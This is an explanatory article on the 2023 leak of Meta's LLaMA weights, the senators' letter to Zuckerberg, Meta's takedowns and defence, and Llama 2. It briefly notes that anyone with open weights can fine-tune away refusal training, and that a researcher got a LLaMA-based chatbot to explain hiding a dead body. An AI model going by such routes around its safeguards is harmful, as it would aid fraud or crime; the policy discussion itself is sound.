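# The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model and the senators' letter to Mark Zuckerberg

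## What Meta released and how the weights got out

LLaMA (short for Large Language Model Meta AI) is a family of four language models that Meta, the parent company of Facebook, announced on February 24, 2023. Meta offered the models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and anyone with a decent internet connection and enough disk space could then download them. On June 6, 2023, two US senators, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued, among other things, that Meta should have foreseen the leak. Their letter came early in a longer debate over whether companies should release the files of powerful AI models at all.

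### Weights and the ways of releasing them

A developer trains a language model by feeding it enormous amounts of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens. A program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called weights or parameters, until the model predicts the next token well. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short piece of code can run or alter the model without the developer's involvement.

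Control over a model therefore depends a good deal on where the weights are stored. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3 and ChatGPT on its own servers and gave customers API access, which let them send text to the models and get text back. The Decoder pointed out that this allows OpenAI to control what people build with the models and to filter violent or sexual content. OpenAI can also cut a customer off. Other developers publish open weights, which anyone may download. Meta chose an option between these two for LLaMA, a gated release, in which the developer gives the weights only to applicants it has approved. However, the developer screens applicants only once. After they download the weights, they have the same files an open release would have given them, and only the licence and their own good faith stop them from passing the files on.

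LLaMA was also a base model, meaning Meta had trained it only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts online as shawwn and who did a lot to spread the leaked files, compared it to autocomplete when speaking to a reporter. A user who wanted to know about relativity had to write the start of a sentence ("Simply put, the theory of relativity is") and let the model finish it, instead of asking a question as with ChatGPT. Developers get a base model to follow instructions by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse requests either, so people who obtained it did not have to remove that behavior first.

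### What LLaMA was

Meta's researchers designed the models to be cheap to run, even if training them cost more. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLaMA*, the paper describing the models, that a smaller model trained for longer ends up cheaper to run than a large one of the same quality. Their 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computing. They trained the models only on publicly available text. About two thirds of it came from CommonCrawl, a huge archive of web pages, with smaller shares from sources such as Wikipedia, GitHub and collections of books. The table gives their figures for each model and the file sizes that Presser later listed.

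| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | GPU-hours of training | Size of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 82,432 | 13.5 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 135,168 | 26.0 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 530,432 | 65.1 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1,022,362 | 130.6 GB |

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the announcement of February 24, said that "today we are publicly releasing LLaMA". Further down the page, it said that Meta would grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academic researchers, to people at organisations in government, civil society and academia, and to industry research laboratories, under a noncommercial licence meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The two statements are compatible only in the sense that Meta published the paper, the code for running the models and a model card (a short document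 on a model's training, intended uses and known risks), and held back only the weights. Because the weights are the part that matters, a reader who stopped at the first paragraph would have been misled.

On its *LLaMA* page on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, Meta told applicants to fill in a Google form. Once Meta approved a request, it emailed the applicant a signed link, a web address containing a code that unlocks the download. The applicant then pasted the link into a small script called download.sh and ran it. According to 80 Level's *Meta's AI Language Model LLaMA Gets Leaked*, many people, including industry researchers, complained that Meta had declined their applications for no apparent reason.

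### The leak

A download link for LLaMA appeared on 4chan on Friday, March 3, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. It was a torrent, a file that lets many computers share a large download among themselves, with no central server to shut down. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* gave a similar date, placing the leak a week after the announcement. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* reported that a user called "llamanon" posted the link in a discussion thread for chatbot hobbyists at about 9:45 p.m. Indian time on Thursday, which would be March 2. Time zones do not explain the difference, since Indian clocks run ahead of American ones. March 3 is the date usually given.

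A user then opened a pull request on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, where anyone can propose a change to a project this way, asking the company to add the torrent link to its instructions. In the title, the user suggested that Meta could "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". The request also included Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine took as a dig at the approval process.

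The torrent included the download script, which contained the personal link that Meta had emailed to the leaker. Meta's instructions required applicants to write their link into the script, so anyone who shared the whole folder would also share the link.

While the slow torrent was downloading, Presser looked through the files that had already arrived, came across the script, and discovered that the link still worked and fetched the models straight from Meta's servers at up to 220 MB per second. Most of this account rests on Presser's word alone, in an interview transcript of March 6 and in notes written during the night of the discovery, apparently March 4 to 5. Presser announced the find on Twitter and put a script on GitHub that let anyone use the link. Meta closed the link within about two hours. It was dead by 2:43 a.m., according to the running log that shawwn kept on the script's page,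 *llama-dl*. Presser left a party with friends to copy all the files to R2, a Cloudflare storage service that charges nothing for outgoing traffic, and at 3:58 a.m. pointed the script at the new copy.

Presser's interview and notes differ in small ways. In the interview, the torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, but the speed recorded in the notes implies about six. The copying took 90 minutes according to the interview, but the log allows at most 75. These discrepancies aren't alarming, since Presser wrote in the notes of being too tired to finish editing them. Presser's estimate of the announcement's effect calls for more caution. The announcement had more than 140,000 views by March 6, and Presser assumed that thousands of people had downloaded the models as a result, but had no download count to support this.

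In the first few days, users complained that LLaMA wrote badly. Presser blamed the settings in Meta's sample code, in particular the lack of any penalty for repetition, which led the model to repeat itself, and published a corrected version. According to Analytics India Magazine, the smallest model at first needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory, but hobbyists got it running on a single RTX 3060, a gaming card, by storing its weights less precisely.

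Nobody has publicly identified the person behind "llamanon", who leaked the weights. Meta could probably have found out who it was. Presser reasoned that the company must have had a list of every link it had sent, and needed only to look for the one in the torrent. He also doubted that the leaker worked at Meta, since an outsider with an approved application would have received that kind of link. Analytics India Magazine described the code in the link as a device for catching leakers, but Meta presented it in its instructions only as the way to download the files. Meta has not said whether it traced the link to anyone.

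### Why copying is hard to stop

Training the 65B model took 1,022,362 GPU-hours, or about 117 years on a single chip. Meta used 2,048 chips at once, and Touvron and colleagues estimated that the training took about 21 days. At the rental price Presser quoted, roughly $2 an hour per chip, that single training run would cost about $2 million, not counting salaries or the months of experiments before it.

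Now the copying. The four models together have 6.7 + 13.0 + 32.5 + 65.2 = 117.4 billion parameters. Meta stored each as two bytes, which makes about 235 GB, and Presser's file list adds up to almost exactly that. At 220 MB per second, 235 GB takes

$$\frac{235{,}000\ \text{MB}}{220\ \text{MB/s}} \approx 1{,}070\ \text{s} \approx 18\ \text{minutes}.$$

Presser's download from Meta's servers peaked at 220 MB per second and took 19 minutes and 21 seconds in full. Downloading the Cloudflare copy took Presser 98 minutes. The torrent, at 11 MB per second, would have taken about six hours.

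Each download makes another possible source. Suppose, as a toy model, that everyone who has the files passes on one full copy every six hours. One copy becomes 16 after a day and 4,096 after three days, which is about how long Meta took to send its first takedown request. The exact figure means little, because in real torrents people stop sharing, and downloaders pass on pieces before they have the whole. But Meta would have had to find every copy to stop the spread, since anyone who wanted the model needed to find only one. The link that Meta managed to close led to its own servers.

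### Meta's response and the copyright question

Meta publicly stood by its approach. In a statement published in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, a spokesperson did not deny the leak, acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and said the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. On March 8, Guzman (2023) wrote in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta would not discontinue its open research practices. Chris Meserole, who directed work on AI at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

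Meanwhile, Meta tried to get the copies removed using takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law that lets copyright owners demand that websites remove infringing material. On March 6 it sent requests to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, which took down the copies in question. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights and posted the wording of the notice, in which Meta called the upload "an unauthorized distribution of Meta Properties". Vice quoted this wording but attributed the notice to GitHub.

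Two weeks later, on March 20, Meta also tried to have Presser's script taken down. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), the contractor OpSec Online asked GitHub to remove the repository (GitHub's word for a project's folder) and to take action against the account holder. The repository held only a page of instructions and a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, which may be why the contractor wrote of "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of Meta's property. GitHub complied. Other users had copied the repository, and because the contractor believed most of those copies were also infringing, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network.

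Behind the notice lay an assumption that nobody had tested, namely that a set of weights can have a copyright owner. Presser set out to contest it. A draft reply dated March 31, apparently the work of a chatbot, since it follows an instruction to write one and still has blanks for the sender's name and address, gave four reasons why LLaMA could not be copyrighted:

- Meta had trained it on public data.
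- It had learned facts and ideas, which copyright does not cover.
- Whatever expression the weights contain cannot be separated from the information in them (lawyers call this merger).
- The weights are the functional product of mathematical procedures, with no creative expression in them.

The argument from public data is the weakest, because text that anyone can download may still be under copyright. LLaMA's training data included Books3, a collection with many copyrighted books that Presser had put together some years before. The argument from function is stronger, because copyright protects what people express, and no person at Meta chose any of the 65 billion numbers. Meta could have answered that its researchers shaped the result through their choices of data and design, but it never had to make that case.

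Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider article in early 2024, reported that Presser's side had filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright. It said that GitHub had then restored the material and that Meta appeared to have taken no further legal action. Under the procedure in GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the company waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice and then restores the material unless the copyright owner has gone to court. GitHub does not have to decide who is right, and Meta apparently did not sue, so the restoration did not settle whether the material was protected by copyright.

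## The senators' letter and the case against the release

By June 2023, the LLaMA files had been circulating for three months and could not be recalled. Blumenthal wrote as chair of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023), part of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Hawley as its ranking member, the senior senator from the minority party. The month before, they had questioned Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at a hearing on AI. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, presented the letter as a follow-up to that hearing.

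The letter was a request, and Meta had no legal duty to reply. But the senators reminded Zuckerberg that the company was already under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

### The argument of the letter

The senators first criticized how Meta released LLaMA. Other companies kept their models on their own servers, while Meta let approved researchers download LLaMA. Within days the full model was on BitTorrent, "regrettably, but predictably," the senators wrote. They thought this significantly increased the sophistication of the AI available to the general public.

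The senators then conceded that open source software and open data could be "an extraordinary resource", and wrote that many experts "compellingly argue" that open access helps people find and fix weaknesses. Researchers who have the full model can run tests that closed systems such as GPT-4 don't readily allow. The senators also worried that keeping AI expertise inside a few companies would stifle competition and entrench the dominant firms. Defenders of open release make much the same points, so the disagreement with Meta was narrower than the letter's tone suggests.

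The main argument against release was that developers lose control of a model once others have copies of its weights. Suppose someone discovers that a chatbot writes convincing phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can close the fraudster's account, filter requests or retrain the model, and every user then gets the corrected version. Once the weights are on thousands of private disks, the developer can still publish a better model, but the old one keeps working and fraudsters have no reason to switch. Central control doesn't prevent all misuse, and the senators listed cases in which people had used ChatGPT for malware, phishing, financial fraud and obscene content involving children. They claimed only that developers can update and control central models "more effectively" "at this stage of technology's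 development".

The senators put the word "leak" in quotation marks, in the opening sentence and in the headline of the press release. They never explained why, but the rest of the letter makes it fairly clear that they thought Meta had made the outcome likely and stood to gain from it. They argued that because so little protected the files, Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread and "must have anticipated" abuse. They added that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had called open models key to the company's commercial success.

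The senators' most serious charge was that Meta "appears to have failed to conduct any meaningful risk assessment" before the release. As evidence, they cited the model card and the research paper, where they said Meta seemed not to have considered the ethical implications of releasing the model. OpenAI had published much more about the risks of ChatGPT and GPT-4, although it kept both models closed.

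The letter ended with nine questions, several of them in parts, and asked for answers by June 15, nine days later.

| What the senators wanted to know | Questions | Details they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| How Meta prepared for the release | 1, 3 | Any assessment of the weights spreading; how many researchers Meta approved and how it vetted them; safeguards against a leak; whom Meta consulted; training to prevent answers useful for fraud, self-harm or cybercrime |
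| What Meta did afterwards | 2, 4 | Efforts to track and limit misuse, including takedown notices; changes to its policy on sharing models |
| How Meta decides on releases in general | 5, 6, 7 | Whether it had considered an API or a sandbox (a closed environment on Meta's own machines); when it would withhold a model because of its abilities or size; whether it would publish its risk evaluations |
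| Whether Meta used its customers' data | 8, 9 | Posts and other data from Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, in LLaMA and in AI research generally |

Question 5 was probably the hardest for Meta. Researchers could have experimented on LLaMA in a sandbox without downloading its weights, so to answer fully, Meta would have had to explain which research required a copy of them. The last two questions had nothing to do with the leak.

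### What Meta had published about the risks

The charge about ethics is wrong if read broadly. Meta AI's *LLaMA Model Card* has a section headed "Ethical considerations", which warns that the training data contains "offensive, harmful and biased content" and that the model will probably reproduce it. The card also lists misinformation as a risk, and tells users not to rely on LLaMA for decisions "central to human life" or build products on it without further work on the risks. Meta also disclosed on the card that it had not trained the model with human feedback, the usual way of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests.

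Touvron and colleagues devoted a section of the paper to bias, toxicity and misinformation. They had the models continue about 100,000 prompts and used an automatic scorer to rate the toxicity of the results from 0 to 1. The largest model averaged 0.128 on plain prompts and 0.141 when the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, so its output was slightly more toxic when it was asked to be polite. On a test of social stereotypes, it was marginally less biased than GPT-3 (66.6 against 67.2, where lower is better). On questions meant to elicit common falsehoods, it answered truthfully 57% of the time, against 28% for the largest GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues wrote that such tests "are not sufficient to fully understand the risks".

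However, these tests all measure what the model does when an ordinary user prompts it, not how much it could help someone commit fraud. Neither the paper nor the model card mentions the possibility of the weights reaching people Meta had not approved. The paper discusses only the benefits of release. Touvron and colleagues hoped it would speed up research, help reduce toxicity and bias, and save carbon emissions because others would not need to repeat the training. Their conclusion describes the models as "released openly", although people had to apply for access.

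So the senators were right about the narrower point, which matters more here. Meta had considered the ethics of the model's output but had published nothing on the ethics of releasing the weights. A short explanation would have been enough. Seventeen days after Meta's announcement, *Alpaca*, by Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford, presented a chatbot built on LLaMA and included a few paragraphs headed "Release decision". The researchers acknowledged that publishing their recipe would help "bad actors" as well as academics, argued that it might also prompt quicker work on defences, and explained why they thought the benefits were greater.

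The senators qualified their claim that Meta made no meaningful risk assessment with the word "appears," and they needed to, because these documents cannot establish it. A company would not normally put an internal security review in a research paper, and the senators' first question asked for that kind of record.

### Vetting and foreseeability

The senators called the distribution "unrestrained and permissive", although earlier in the letter they had correctly described it as a download for approved researchers. How strict the approval was is hard to establish. The Decoder, citing numerous Reddit comments, reported that Meta gave out access "without much questioning". Jack Clark (2023) wrote in *Import AI 319*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that Meta had sent the weights to "seemingly anyone with a .edu address", the ending that American universities use. But some researchers complained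 that Meta had turned them down for no apparent reason. Both accounts could be true if Meta's staff checked little more than each applicant's affiliation, which would also explain why they rejected some serious researchers but approved someone who leaked the model.

Meta seems to have reused the form of release it had chosen for an earlier family of language models. *OPT* (2022), the paper on those models, offered the largest one on request to the same categories of applicant, in nearly the same words, and Meta published the smaller ones outright. But LLaMA was far more attractive to steal, since its 13B version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and ran on a single chip.

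Clark provides the best evidence that the leak was foreseeable. At the end of February he drafted an item offering to bet $100 that the weights would be on a torrent service within six months. They appeared on one before he could publish it. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, but his forecast is still good evidence because he wrote it down before the leak.

The senators' only evidence that Meta wanted the leak, rather than merely foresaw it, was LeCun's remark about commercial success, for which they gave no source. Meta began sending takedown requests three days after the torrent appeared, which suggests it didn't want the leak. It seems more likely that Meta expected some leakage and didn't think it would matter very much.

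### The examples of misuse

The senators argued that LLaMA lacked safeguards by comparing it with ChatGPT. They wrote that ChatGPT refuses when asked to "write a note pretending to be someone's son asking for money", while LLaMA writes it. They also mentioned answers involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism. They did not say who ran these tests or on which version of the model.

The result is believable, since LLaMA was a base model with no training to refuse. But the comparison mixes two differences, because OpenAI had both trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests and kept its weights private. A model without that training would have written the note even on OpenAI's servers. A version of LLaMA trained to refuse might have declined at first, but anyone with the weights could have fine-tuned it to comply. The comparison therefore shows that Meta left out a safeguard, but not how much that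 safeguard would have helped once the weights were public. The example is also mild, because most people can write a begging letter without help. Thousands of such letters, each written for its recipient, would be worrying.

The senators' real-world examples were weaker. They wrote that people had used LLaMA to "generate profiles and automate conversations on Tinder". The article they cited, Vice's *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*, describes a small group of hobbyists who had to copy the model's lines into the dating app by hand. The programmer who ran the project thought it was "just a matter of time" before someone automated this. When Vice's reporters tried GPT-4, a closed model, it also wrote Tinder profiles, and they were better.

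The senators also misstated a statistic about deepfakes. They wrote that pornographic deepfakes made with Stable Diffusion, an open model, "disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". But the headline in their footnote gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic, and Stable Diffusion generated still images.

Alpaca supports the senators' case in a way they didn't mention, because it showed that turning LLaMA into a usable chatbot was cheap. Taori and colleagues started with 175 instructions and human-written answers, and used an OpenAI model to expand them into 52,000 examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on these examples for three hours on eight chips, which cost under $100. The five student authors compared the two models' answers blind, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. This was a small test with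 the authors as judges, but it did show that the chatbot was usable.

Stanford took the public demo down on March 21, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The senators attributed the removal to "incorrect information and troubling responses". They didn't mention the costs, which appear in the headline of their source, Gizmodo's *Stanford Researchers Take Down Alpaca AI Due to ‘Hallucinations’ and Rising Costs*. Stanford's statement cited hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", and added that the demo had mostly served its purpose. The problem with the filters partly supports the senators' account.

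Stanford could switch off the Alpaca demo because it ran on a server Stanford controlled, but the training data and code stayed on GitHub. Anyone with the leaked 7B weights could rebuild Alpaca for the price of the fine-tuning, without the demo's content filter and hidden watermark. Alpaca therefore illustrated the senators' argument about control much better than it illustrated bad answers, which is what they used it for.

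### Other critics of the release

After the leak, security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing", gHacks' *Brace for impact* reported. Spammers already sent messages by the million, but convincing letters to individual victims took skilled fraudsters time to write. A language model can produce such letters in almost no time, and if it runs on the fraudster's own computer, no company can see the requests or close the account. CyberScoop judged that spam and disinformation would be easy to produce with LLaMA, while adapting it to more specialised harmful tasks would take a fair amount of technical skill.

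Clark's concern was about abilities that nobody had found yet. Developers don't know everything their models can do, so each widely distributed model carries some chance that a user will discover something dangerous in it after the developer has lost the power to respond. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 1% per model and independent from one model to the next. Among 50 released models, the chance that at least one turns out dangerous is

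$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

Real models resemble one another, so the chances aren't independent, and nobody knows the true probability. The argument holds as long as the risk is above zero and the releases continue. Clark expected more releases because Meta was using open access to set itself apart from its rivals, and other companies had similar incentives. He called this a "race to the bottom", from maximal control of models to maximal diffusion.

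Clark was more careful than the press made him sound. He described the worry about unknown abilities as common among people who work on AI policy. He wrote that he was not claiming the spread of LLaMA was "necessarily bad per se", and he expected a lot of good science to come out of it. CyberScoop quoted the warnings but left out both qualifications.

Chris Meserole objected to Meta's halfway position between open and closed release. He wanted models "open enough that we can understand what the risks are" without making those risks easy to exploit, and he gave Meta credit for trying. But once the weights were available by torrent, the licence kept out law-abiding university researchers who lacked approval and did not stop fraudsters. Stanford's Alpaca team, for example, withheld its model's weights while it asked Meta for guidance, even though anyone could already download LLaMA, the model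 Alpaca was built on.

This is a strong argument against gated release, but it doesn't settle what to do instead. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made the same observation about rule-followers and rule-breakers and concluded that Meta should make such models widely available. The senators, who asked about APIs and sandboxes, seemed to favor keeping the weights on Meta's own servers.

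### The hearing of July 25, 2023

Seven weeks after the letter, the subcommittee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The official record is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Nobody from Meta testified, and none of the three was there to defend open release, so their broad agreement is weaker evidence than it might have been.

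Open models first came up in a discussion of elections. Bengio pointed out that someone could take a published model and tune it for a task such as trolling, at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train. At first he told the senators that he didn't know how to fix this. When Blumenthal invited suggestions, Bengio proposed that companies "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models". He thought government could make this happen because so few companies could train them.

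Near the end, Blumenthal returned to the subject and brought up the letter. He called open source "a complicated issue" and repeated that it could be an extraordinary resource. He said Meta had released the first LLaMA "with not much consideration of risk". He granted that the newly released second version came with more documentation of safety work, but suspected that business decisions were driving the company.

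Bengio said he had been "a staunch advocate of open source" for his whole career, but he made an exception for the tiny minority of code that could be dangerous. He argued that as models improve, a malicious user needs less expertise and computing power to do serious harm with them. He wanted government to define dangerous systems, keep revising the definition, and make sure that someone evaluates future models against it before release. He also quoted his colleague Geoffrey Hinton, who had asked whether people would allow open source nuclear bombs if bombs were software. Bengio recommended ethics boards for universities, like those in medicine, because a rich bad actor could scale up code that academics had published.

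Amodei saw room for small and medium open models, and considered the risks of those released so far, including LLaMA, "relatively limited". But he was alarmed by the direction of development. He expected that within two or three years the most advanced models would be of real help to people planning biological attacks, and he thought open models were on the same path. He also made the senators' argument about control in more detail. A company that runs its own model can monitor how people use it, change what it will do and revoke a user's access, but it loses these powers when it releases the weights. He accepted that there might be ways to release a model with guardrails that are harder to remove, and wanted Congress to challenge the advocates of openness to find them. He objected to the term "open source" for models on which large companies spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars,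 because it suggests small developers sharing their work.

Russell argued that if a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets and a customer built a bomb, a warning on the packet would not free the company from blame. He wanted investigators to be able to trace harmful output to the model that produced it and to that model's source. He also thought open source developers had to start considering whether they should be liable for what they release.

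Hawley did not join this exchange. Earlier in the afternoon he had pressed Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, reportedly at least 10%, and called a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI "the true nightmare". The letter he had signed contained the same worry, in its concessions to open source. Bengio's proposal would have left the largest models with a handful of companies, and neither senator raised this problem with the witnesses.

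## Meta's defence and how its position changed

No written reply from Meta to the letter appears to be public, though the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law had asked for one by June 15, 2023. VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, but told a company meeting that week that Meta kept its "commitment to an open science-based approach to AI research". According to the U.S. Senate record, Blumenthal did not mention a reply when he brought up the letter at the July hearing. Meta may have answered privately, as companies often do with congressional offices. Its defence has to be pieced together from what its leaders said elsewhere.

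### What Zuckerberg and LeCun argued

The fullest version of Meta's defence is in *Mark Zuckerberg*, a long interview that the computer scientist Lex Fridman published on his podcast on June 8, two days after the letter. The interview wasn't a reply to the letter, since neither man mentioned it while discussing LLaMA, and they may have recorded the conversation before it arrived.

Zuckerberg said Meta had been unsure whether to allow commercial use of the first LLaMA, so it postponed that decision and released the model for research only. Fridman suggested that Meta had probably anticipated the leak. Zuckerberg answered that the company had shared the model with researchers, and when Fridman described the aim as a "slow release", he said "Yeah". He did not take the chance to say that the leak had surprised him, but a one-word reply is weak evidence that Meta expected it. He later said Meta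 had shared the model with so many researchers that "it did leave the building".

He didn't seem troubled by this. He said Meta had made clear that nobody was allowed to use LLaMA in a commercial product, and that reputable companies had respected that. This may well be true, but it doesn't answer the senators' complaint, which was about spammers and fraudsters.

Zuckerberg also argued that open source software is generally safer because more people inspect it and find its security flaws. This works for ordinary software because users install the fixes to protect themselves. Outsiders can also find flaws in an open model, and Meta can use what they learn in its next one, but this doesn't address the senators' objection that bad actors would still have the old model.

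Meta also benefited from outside work on LLaMA. In a project called llama.cpp, programmers had rewritten the code that runs the model so that it worked on a laptop. Zuckerberg said Meta could now run its own versions with far less computing power. He compared this to the Open Compute Project, in which Meta had published its server designs partly because wider use would make the servers cheaper for Meta too.

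Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, put the commercial case more bluntly. "The platform that will win will be the open one," he said in a May 2023 New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. According to the article, Meta's strategy was to secure its place in the next wave of technology by having software developers everywhere build on its tools. LeCun also said that progress is faster in the open, and that the public and governments would not accept AI controlled by companies like Google and Meta.

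The senators probably got LeCun's remark about commercial success from this interview. Their paraphrase is a little stronger than his words, but fair to the article. But a company that hopes to own the platform needs other businesses to build products on it, which LLaMA's licence forbade, so the commercial motive explains Meta's next release much better than it explains the leak.

LeCun argued that the main obstacle to misuse is distributing the content. A small number of people could already produce disinformation and hate speech, he said, and social networks could stop it from spreading. This argument works for posts on Facebook, but much less well for phishing emails, and not at all for advice that the user keeps private. The same article reported that Moussa Doumbouya, a Stanford researcher, had got Stanford's LLaMA-based chatbot to explain how to dispose of a dead body without being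 caught. In a private chat, Doumbouya compared distributing the technology to "a grenade available to everyone in a grocery store".

Zuckerberg limited his case to the models of the day, which he called "very basic tools". He said nobody thought LLaMA was anywhere near superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Meta would need to think much harder about releasing something closer to that, he said, and had not decided what it would do. But a model could help with serious crimes long before it became superintelligent, and Amodei's warning to the senators about biological attacks concerned models of this kind. The senators had also asked whether Meta had guidelines for withholding models with particular abilities, and Zuckerberg offered none.

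### How far LLaMA was from the frontier

Zuckerberg said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the LLaMA models were generally "an order of magnitude smaller" than those of OpenAI and Google. This is nearly right for Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters, about 8.3 times the 65 billion of the largest LLaMA model. He was guessing about GPT-4, as he more or less admitted, because OpenAI had not disclosed its size.

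But size is a poor measure of what a model can do. MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, covers 57 academic and professional subjects. Its multiple-choice questions have four options each, so guessing scores about 25%. The table combines results that Touvron and colleagues collected with two from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

| Model | Parameters | Access in spring 2023 | MMLU score |
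|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | Open weights | 33.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | API | 43.9% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | Leaked | 46.9% |
| PaLM-62B | 62 billion | Closed | 53.7% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | Closed | 60.0% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65 billion | Leaked | 63.4% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | Closed | 67.5% |
| PaLM-540B | 540 billion | Closed | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Undisclosed | API | 70.0% |
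| GPT-4 | Undisclosed | API | 86.4% |

PaLM-540B was more than eight times the size of LLaMA-65B and scored 6 points higher. LLaMA-65B was about three times the size of GPT-NeoX, an earlier open model, and scored 30 points higher. Comparing the models by parameter count therefore exaggerates Google's lead and understates LLaMA's improvement over GPT-NeoX.

A model's ability depends on the amount and quality of its training text as well as its size. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, a model four times as large, and LLaMA-65B scored nearly 10 points more than PaLM-62B, which was almost the same size. Meta had deliberately given its small models long training runs, so comparing models by size was bound to understate LLaMA's ability relative to its rivals. Zuckerberg acknowledged that LLaMA performed well for its size, but he still relied on size when he argued that release was safe.

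LLaMA did less well on MMLU than on some other tests, and Touvron and colleagues thought this was because they had trained it on relatively few books and academic papers. Among eight tests of common-sense reasoning, LLaMA-65B beat PaLM-540B on most of those where both had scores.

Fine-tuning narrowed the gap further. In one simple experiment, Touvron and colleagues briefly trained LLaMA-65B to follow instructions, and its score rose to 68.9%, about one point below GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the original ChatGPT. They described this as still far from the best result, citing 77.4% for another OpenAI model. Meta did not release this version, but people with the leaked weights could make something similar.

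LLaMA's lead over earlier open models depends on which model it is compared with. Google had already published the weights of Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, which scored 55.1%. The fine-tuned LLaMA scored about 14 points higher, compared with the 30-point gap between LLaMA and GPT-NeoX. The senators' claim of a "significant increase in the sophistication" of public models still holds, but the increase is smaller than the comparison with GPT-NeoX alone would suggest.

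OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, eleven days after the torrent appeared. By June, Zuckerberg could fairly say that LLaMA was behind the frontier, since it got 36.6% of the MMLU questions wrong and GPT-4 only 13.6%. When Meta chose to release LLaMA in February, the gap between it and the models available to the public was much smaller.

### Llama 2 and the senators' questions

On July 18, 2023, six weeks after the letter, Meta released Llama 2. It no longer vetted applicants for research credentials, so anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and build commercial products with them. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, in practice Meta's largest rivals, needed separate permission. The licence also forbade using Llama 2's output to improve other language models. A use policy banned fraud, malware, weapons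 development and other harmful uses.

Meta published each size as a base model and as a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests. The release addressed some of the senators' questions in practice, although it wasn't a direct reply to their letter.

| Question | What Llama 2 revealed |
|---|---|
| 1. How Meta prepared for a leak of LLaMA | Nothing about the first model's risk assessment or the vetting of researchers |
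| 2. How Meta tracked and limited misuse | A use policy, but no account of what people had done with LLaMA |
| 3. Training against harmful answers | A substantial answer for the new chat models, none for LLaMA |
| 4. Changes to Meta's sharing policy | Wider access, with more safety work before release |
| 5. APIs, sandboxes and the need for full access | Meta again chose downloads and did not show that research required them |
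| 6. When Meta would withhold a model | One example, but no general rule |
| 7. Whether Meta would publish its risk evaluations | Largely yes, in a long research paper and a guide for developers |
| 8. Customer data in LLaMA | Nothing about LLaMA, but a denial for Llama 2 |
| 9. Customer data in AI research generally | No general answer |

The example for question 6 was a 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Meta wrote in its Llama 2 paper that it was delaying this version because it had not had enough time for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. So Meta was willing to hold back a model for safety reasons, at least temporarily. Size was not the criterion, since Meta released the larger 70-billion-parameter version.

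Meta's statements about customer data are hard to reconcile. Zuckerberg said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Meta was training the next LLaMA with more data "from across our services". The Llama 2 paper, published the following month, said the training data included none from Meta's products or services. Zuckerberg may have meant versions for Meta's own apps, but he didn't say so.

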